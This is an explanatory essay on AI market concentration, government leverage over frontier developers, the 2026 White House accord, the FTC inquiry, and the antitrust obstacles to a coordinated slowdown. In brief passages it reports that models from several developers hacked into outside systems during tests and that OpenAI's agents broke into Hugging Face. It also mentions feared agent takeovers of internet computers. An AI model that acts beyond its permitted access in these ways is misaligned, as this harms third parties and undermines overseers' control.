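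Large developers can also afford to do what a government asks. An outside audit costing $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a developer with $100 million in sales.

The number of inspections falls by less than the number of firms does. If two developers merge and keep training as many models as before, the government has just as many to review.

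Concentration also lets a government control many applications through a single developer. A developer can monitor requests from thousands of applications and block all of those requests with one decision. When the US government ordered Anthropic's most capable models offline in June, it didn't have to find every company that used them. If each of those companies had trained its own model, the government would have needed a separate order for each.

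### Depending on the firms under inspection

A government agency's leverage over a supplier depends on what the agency would lose by leaving. Suppose one developer's model saves the agency $100 million a year and the next-best model would save it $90 million. Switching would cost the agency $10 million a year. If there is no other adequate model, leaving would cost the full $100 million, and the agency may tolerate a good deal of carelessness from the developer before it leaves.

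Large firms also have more reason to influence the rules. If a favourable rule is worth $100 million to the industry, a developer with 40% of the market gains $40 million and one with 2% gains $2 million. A few firms can agree on a common proposal more easily than fifty can, although competitors with different businesses often want different rules.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) warns that outside researchers without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier models. Universities can get computing power from large technology companies through credits or partnerships, but this may steer their research towards topics that suit those companies. Having more developers would give an evaluator more places to work, but wouldn't help it examine a developer that refused access.

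Finally, a failure in one model can spread to every product built on it. Suppose 10,000 applications depend on AI models, and each model has a 10% chance of failing seriously in a given year. If all the applications use the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all fail together. If they are spread evenly across five models that fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in 100,000, but there is a 41% chance that at least one model fails. In both cases, an average of 1,000 applications fail each year. Concentration makes failures rarer but larger, which is worse for a hospital that needs another service to turn to. Five models would offer less protection if they shared a weakness or all ran on the same company's cloud.

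Marciniak describes the power that comes from such dependence as "private governance". A developer can use its terms of service to decide what research its customers may do with a model and when they lose access to it. The danger is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to appeal. Having more developers directly changes only how easily people can replace one, so ten secretive developers with no appeals process could still treat people badly. Marciniak reviews other research rather than measuring how often this happens, and says that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights.

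### From market power to political power

Korinek and Vipra take the concern about dependence further. If models could do any intellectual work that people can do, the market for models would in effect be the whole economy, and the companies that controlled the leading models would have social and political power as well as money. Korinek and Vipra therefore think competition policy could protect the public from excessive concentration of power, not just from high prices. They call such models speculative but consider them worth preparing for.

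Developers could gain some political power well before then. If a company's model ran a country's tax offices and hospitals, lawmakers would probably listen to the company on AI law without being threatened. But governments can fine companies, prosecute them or exclude them from public contracts. A government may also find it easier to make three developers serve its aims than thirty, so concentration could increase the state's power rather than the companies'.

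### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had admitted that their models had hacked into outside systems during tests. The accord is under 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promised strong internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and said they would keep their models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways". Internal teams and an outside auditor or evaluator would check their work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) adds that the accord calls for independent board oversight.

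Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord's last paragraph mentions that laws might make sense later.

One of those executives, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote most of the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts reports that he came up with the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials also helped shape the text.

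The companies gained the most in September, because they influenced the terms and gave up little that anyone could enforce. The government gained some leverage in December, when it published dates for the commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the six companies agreed to do. By December 31, each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must set minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

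Outsiders can now see whether a company misses a date, but the commitments are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also hire their own auditors. An auditor that specialises in frontier developers has few possible clients, so it may be reluctant to upset one. If it had six clients paying equal fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income.

The small number of developers helps explain how quickly the accord came together. Zuckerberg could send a draft to the people who mattered and have their signatures within about a week. But governments can also get voluntary promises from a larger group. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records that 15 companies made commitments to President Biden in 2023 and that Apple joined them the next year. Trump's accord also lacked some of the industry's largest companies.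 Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

The number of firms does not explain why the accord was so weak, because governments facing the same few developers made different choices. A week before the accord, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration calling for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign it.

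### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can demand evidence that a company hasn't volunteered. The day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

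On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to make senior executives testify. The inquiry focuses on unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so the FTC could act if a company told customers that its model was safe while knowing otherwise. The inquiry is less useful against a dangerous experiment that a company never advertised and that harmed no consumer.

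The FTC's leverage here came mainly from its legal powers. It can send the same kind of demand to two companies or twenty, though its staff can review documents from two companies faster. The number of overseers also mattered. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot, so OpenAI couldn't resolve all its problems by reaching an understanding with the White House.

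The inquiry may also give the voluntary commitments more force. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. In October the task force told developers to report and fix incidents immediately, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A developer that ignores the warning knows that one of the officials behind it runs an agency that can demand its records.

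The effect on independent evaluators is less clear. In *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) report for Semafor that the organisations under investigation include METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites a milder CBS account, that the agency planned to request information from METR. The FTC may only want to know what METR found. However, if developers expect regulators to obtain whatever they show an evaluator, they may show it less. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission can't do much about that, and the public would lose one of its few independent sources of information.

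### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The US Defense Department had been using Claude when it got into a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over what the military could do with the model. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products the government considers unsafe to rely on.

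Each side tried to use the other's dependence. The department had built Anthropic's model into its systems, so Anthropic could hope that the department would accept limits rather than replace the model. The department could threaten far more than its own contract. Suppose Anthropic earned $200 million a year from the military and $2 billion from defence contractors that also used Claude for civilian work. If the department could make those contractors choose between Claude and military business, Anthropic could lose up to $2.2 billion a year, eleven times what it earned from the military directly.

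In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against that wider threat. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department could choose another supplier but could not tell other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it. Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

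A month later, Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington under a different rule. An appeals court ruled two to one that the department could keep Claude out of its systems and out of defence work. The majority found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Unlike a rifle manufacturer, an AI developer can change its product after a customer has started using it.

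The department ended up with more leverage than Anthropic. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven, a military system made by Palantir. It therefore took the department at most about seven months to stop relying on Claude. Anthropic kept the right to refuse terms and, under Lin's ruling, some protection from punishment elsewhere, but it could not make the department accept its limits.

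The number of developers explains part of this result. The department could leave because other companies sold capable models. Anthropic already led in sales to businesses, but its refusal would have been much harder to get around if it had been the only supplier. The government's size and legal power, which it would have had in any market, explain the rest.

This case also suggests that more leverage over developers does not always mean more safety. The government used its leverage against limits that Anthropic had set for safety and ethical reasons. People who trust elected governments to decide how an army uses AI may welcome that, while people who fear mass surveillance may wish Anthropic had been harder to replace.

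### Application makers as witnesses and as buffers

Independent application makers provide oversight that few users could. Spellbook, for example, tests models far more carefully than a lawyer who buys a subscription is likely to. If it finds that a model has become less reliable, it can move all its customers' work to another developer. It can also complain in public, as Windsurf did when Anthropic cut its supply of Claude models.

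If developers absorb these businesses, large banks and law firms can still test models themselves, but smaller customers will lose an expert buyer that acted partly on their behalf. Regulators will also lose companies that know the developers well and have a commercial reason to report their faults. An application maker owned by a developer is unlikely to publish tests showing that a competitor's model is safer.

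When different companies build the model and the application, it can be harder to find out who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses a claim. The insurer may blame the company that built the agent, that company may blame the model, and the model's developer may blame the insurer's instructions. Marciniak describes the same problem in workplaces, where people find it harder to challenge an automated decision when several companies hold the relevant data, documents and expertise. If the model's developer also built the agent, an investigator could get most of the records from one company, and that company would have fewer others to blame.

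Absorption would therefore make known failures easier to investigate but make it harder for regulators to learn of others. It would help a regulator with strong legal powers and expert staff, but one that relies on complaints and voluntary disclosure would lose more than it gained.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Control through a few developers works only while people have to use those developers' servers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it, see what they ask it, stop them from changing it or force them to install a safer version. The government could order hosting firms such as Fireworks to stop offering it, but people who already had a copy could keep using it.

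Open-weight models also put part of the market outside the White House accord. Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models Harvey and Thomson Reuters adapted, did not sign it. Meta signed, but two weeks later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta can test such a model before release, but its internal safety team can't monitor how others use it afterwards.

The same freedom makes users less dependent on the developer. Researchers can study an open-weight model without asking its developer for access, as long as they have enough computing power to run it. An army that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the supplier will change it during a dispute, although it still has to check the copy for hidden faults. The army also escapes any limits the supplier might want to enforce.

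The further open-weight models lag behind frontier models, the more control the leading developers keep. If an open-weight model can do the same dangerous task nine months after a frontier model, restricting the frontier model gives defenders nine months to prepare. Inspecting six companies could be useful during those months, but it could not stop people from using the open-weight model after its release.

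## Whether developers may agree to slow down

If no developer will slow down alone, several could agree to slow down together. Such an agreement is easier to reach and enforce when there are few developers. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be forming a cartel, which can be a crime in the United States. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement of this kind.

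### Why a small group can keep an agreement

Suppose an agreement earns the developers that keep it $120 billion a year in profit, split equally. A developer that secretly breaks it takes the whole $120 billion for one year, after which the others retaliate and nobody makes a profit. With three developers, each would have earned $40 billion a year, so the cheat gains an extra $80 billion and loses it over the next two years. With twelve, each would have earned $10 billion a year, so the cheat gains an extra $110 billion and loses it over the next eleven years.

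A slowdown would be harder to enforce than a price cartel. Members of a price cartel can see one another's prices and respond to a cut within weeks. Developers can't easily tell whether a competitor's processors are training a new model or serving customers, and by the time they discover a violation, the violator may have a lead that the others can't close. Developers outside the agreement, such as Moonshot, could also catch up while the members waited.

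Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each developer let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents and confirm that the developer was keeping its promises. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Cartels have also needed to check on their members, and some have used a trade association to collect sales figures and expose anyone selling too much.

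### From a staff letter to a lawsuit

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter about competitive pressure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development.

Amodei took up the idea in the essay, published on September 12, and gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

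The plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage is the main attraction of an agreement for a developer that fears losing customers. An antitrust lawyer would find it suspicious, because customers usually benefit when companies compete for that advantage.

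The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind all publicly said yes that same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had objected two days earlier. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They hope to represent other paying subscribers across the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. They argue that a joint slowdown reduces what subscribers get for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

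Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and a new model would make it worth $10 a month more to each user. If the developers together delay that model by three months, each subscriber pays the same $60 but gets $30 less in value. Ten million subscribers would lose $300 million, and triple damages would be $900 million.

The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding among themselves whether to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own initiative, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

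These four plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than the secret emails that plaintiffs in cartel cases often look for. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

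The plaintiffs treat Amodei's mention of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This inference is weak, because a company that asks for a waiver may be waiting to receive it before coordinating. Altman's and Lehane's statements help the plaintiffs more, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay anything.

A court will want facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors may lawfully make similar choices. Public support for a proposal is not yet a promise to hold back a particular model. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed subscribers, which is hard to do while the developers keep releasing new models. News outlets do not seem to have reported any ruling in the case by early December 2026.

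### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety, in which the government would not have to take part. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The waiver would let developers compare dangers and precautions, while the broad exemption would also let them decide together when to release better models to customers.

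Neither version found much support in Washington. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies were asking for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits themselves. The two requests are compatible if an exemption is meant to cover the time before regulation arrives, but a company that mainly wanted the exemption would also have good reason to make both.

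A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects a company from competitors, so by "moat-digging" the administration means that the leaders want to keep others out. Whether a slowdown would do that depends on its terms. Suppose the leading developer is nine months ahead of a start-up. If only the leader has to wait 90 days, the start-up can cut the gap to about six months, but if both have to wait, the gap stays at nine. Expensive audits that every developer has to pay for would protect the leaders more, because a start-up has less revenue to cover them.

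A slowdown among the leading developers would also tend to preserve their ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei is sincere.

### What American law says about agreements between competitors

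Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Unlike the rules on a single firm's conduct, it applies to companies of any size. Courts treat some agreements as unlawful in themselves, including agreements to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. A plaintiff who proves such an agreement doesn't have to show that it harmed competition, and the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.

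For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which follows much the same steps as the test in the American *Microsoft* case. The companies can defend an agreement by showing that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible. They can still lose if they could have achieved the same benefit through a less restrictive agreement.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) limits what counts as a benefit. The society's code of ethics stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap and unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true. It held that companies can't rely on "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and that an exception for dangerous goods and services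 would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in a particular industry has to persuade Congress.

This is a serious obstacle for AI developers, because they too say that competition leads to unsafe work. The court's reasoning did not depend on how many people were at risk, though developers could point out that an AI catastrophe might kill far more people than a collapsed bridge.

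Two car industry cases show that authorities can treat slower technical progress as a harm even without price fixing. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting that they had done so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. The Commission accepted some of the companies' cooperation, such as a standard design for the filler opening for exhaust-cleaning fluid.

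The carmakers were delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be delaying products they consider dangerous. That difference would matter a great deal to the public, but less to a court that follows *Professional Engineers*.

### Sharing test results

A developer might find that its model gives useful instructions for making a toxin when a user breaks the request into harmless-looking steps, and tell its competitors so that they can check their own models. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to this exchange. The developers should have a good defence, because they would still compete on price, quality and release dates, and customers would get safer products sooner. Developers already share some safety findings. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results.

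Sharing results becomes a problem when they contain commercial information. A developer that tells its competitors that a much stronger model will be ready in March helps them decide how fast to move. If they learn that nobody will release anything before June, they can all slow down without making any promise. Having few developers increases this danger, because even anonymous results may be easy to trace to one company. The developers could reduce the risk by sending their results to an outside body that passes on only the dangers and remedies, or by publishing them as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

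### A common safety standard

Developers could also agree not to sell a model until it passes certain tests. A developer whose model passed in March could then release it in March, even if a competitor needed until June. Developers would still compete to be first, and those that were good at safety work would have an advantage. They would lose that advantage if the standard required everyone to wait until June.

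Industries often write such standards through organisations with published procedures, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. Companies can still misuse the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the organisation that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the maker of plastic pipes could sue over this, even though the organisation had followed its rules.

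The equivalent in AI might be a standard that forbids developers to publish their models' weights. There are good safety arguments for such a ban, since nobody can recall a published model, but it would also remove the cheap competition that limits what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. The standard would be easier to defend if the organisation included makers of open-weight models and applications, gave its reasons, and set tests that any developer could take. If the members persuaded cloud companies not to serve developers that refused the standard, a court might treat that as a boycott.

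Congress has reduced the antitrust risk for standards organisations that register with the government. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs who win can recover only their actual losses, not triple damages. But this protection does not cover the companies that help write the standard.

### A joint delay in training

The riskiest agreement would be a promise by several developers to stop their largest training runs for 90 days. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, which is unlawful in itself. It might instead apply the rule of reason because it had never seen such an agreement, or because the pause was a small part of a larger project. For example, a two-week pause by four developers might be necessary for outsiders to test all their models in the same way.

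The developers would then need a benefit that the rule of reason accepts. Their best argument is probably that customers want safe models but can't judge safety for themselves, so a delay gives customers a better product than competition would. The argument works reasonably well for faults that harm customers, such as leaked documents, but badly for a catastrophe that mostly harms other people, because preventing one is not a benefit to competition.

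A plaintiff would also ask why each developer couldn't pause on its own. In models of racing, a developer that waits alone may lose to one that doesn't. But developers who gave that answer would be arguing that competition is the problem, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). Without help from Congress, a joint delay would therefore be a large legal risk even for developers with the best motives.

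Informal government support would not remove the antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and approved. The White House accord would not protect developers that later agreed on a delay.

### Exemption or guidance

The conflict between cooperation on AI safety and competition law is older than the 2026 proposals. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined it, mainly under EU law, in a 2021 article for the Yale Journal of Law and Technology. They reviewed proposed forms of cooperation for responsible AI development, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building human-level AI and start helping it. They found possible conflicts with competition law and suggested ways for companies to reduce them. EU law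 also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it can exempt those that improve products or technology if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. In 2021 these questions were mostly about the future, because the companies had not yet proposed to slow down together.

Congress would have to grant an American exemption, and there are precedents. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate. The Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act within a government-approved plan, and officials chair the meetings where companies draw up the plan. That is much stricter than a waiver for conversations without the government. But even a strict exemption would only allow a slowdown, so a developer that preferred to race could stay out of it.

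Most of the experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. The Chamber, America's largest business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts from across the political spectrum in November. It published their answers without names or a count, so the size of the majority is unknown.

One expert recalled a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought *Professional Engineers* might bar the authorities from weighing safety against competition at all. This expert also worried that if the authorities did weigh safety, they would start to weigh other social goals too, but still wanted guidance because the authorities can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law.

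Several of the experts suggested business review letters. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A letter could work well for sharing test results or writing a standard, since the companies would have to set out exactly what they planned. However, a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. Companies planning a joint delay would also have to request the letter from officials who had already accused them of creating barriers to competition.

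Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They propose a way to organise safety talks until the federal government provides better leadership. Separating talks from an exemption is useful because developers can already discuss most dangers lawfully if they avoid prices, customers and release plans. An exemption would mainly let them limit competition.

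### A delay required by law

If a law required every developer to wait, the developers would not need to agree with one another. Competitors may also lobby for such a law together, because courts protect joint requests to the government even when the competitors hope to gain from them. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation on the grounds that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

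*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) sets out principles for a law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposal's five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. These last two points count against the view that Anthropic only wants protection, since a company that did would probably ask for weaker state laws and less liability.

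According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks objected more broadly to an AI regulator, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He expected models to wait for approval while Chinese developers faced no such limits. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its lead.

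Sacks's concern about China is stronger than the charge of capture. A 90-day wait would shorten American developers' lead by up to 90 days each time it applied, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States can restrain China in other ways. Capture is a smaller worry if officials write the tests and set the length of the wait, because the leading developers would then have less control than under their own agreement. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz, however, strongly supports keeping state laws and liability, and his main complaint is that Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

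In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by two opponents of the bill, describes it as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. A ban would solve the antitrust problem, but it would give the government far more power over developers than a waiting period would.

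Until Congress acts, developers can slow down separately. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. These delays are lawful if Anthropic chose them on its own, and other developers may copy them without an agreement. The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic may have wanted to test a shorter wait first, or it may be willing to wait that much longer only if its competitors have to wait too.
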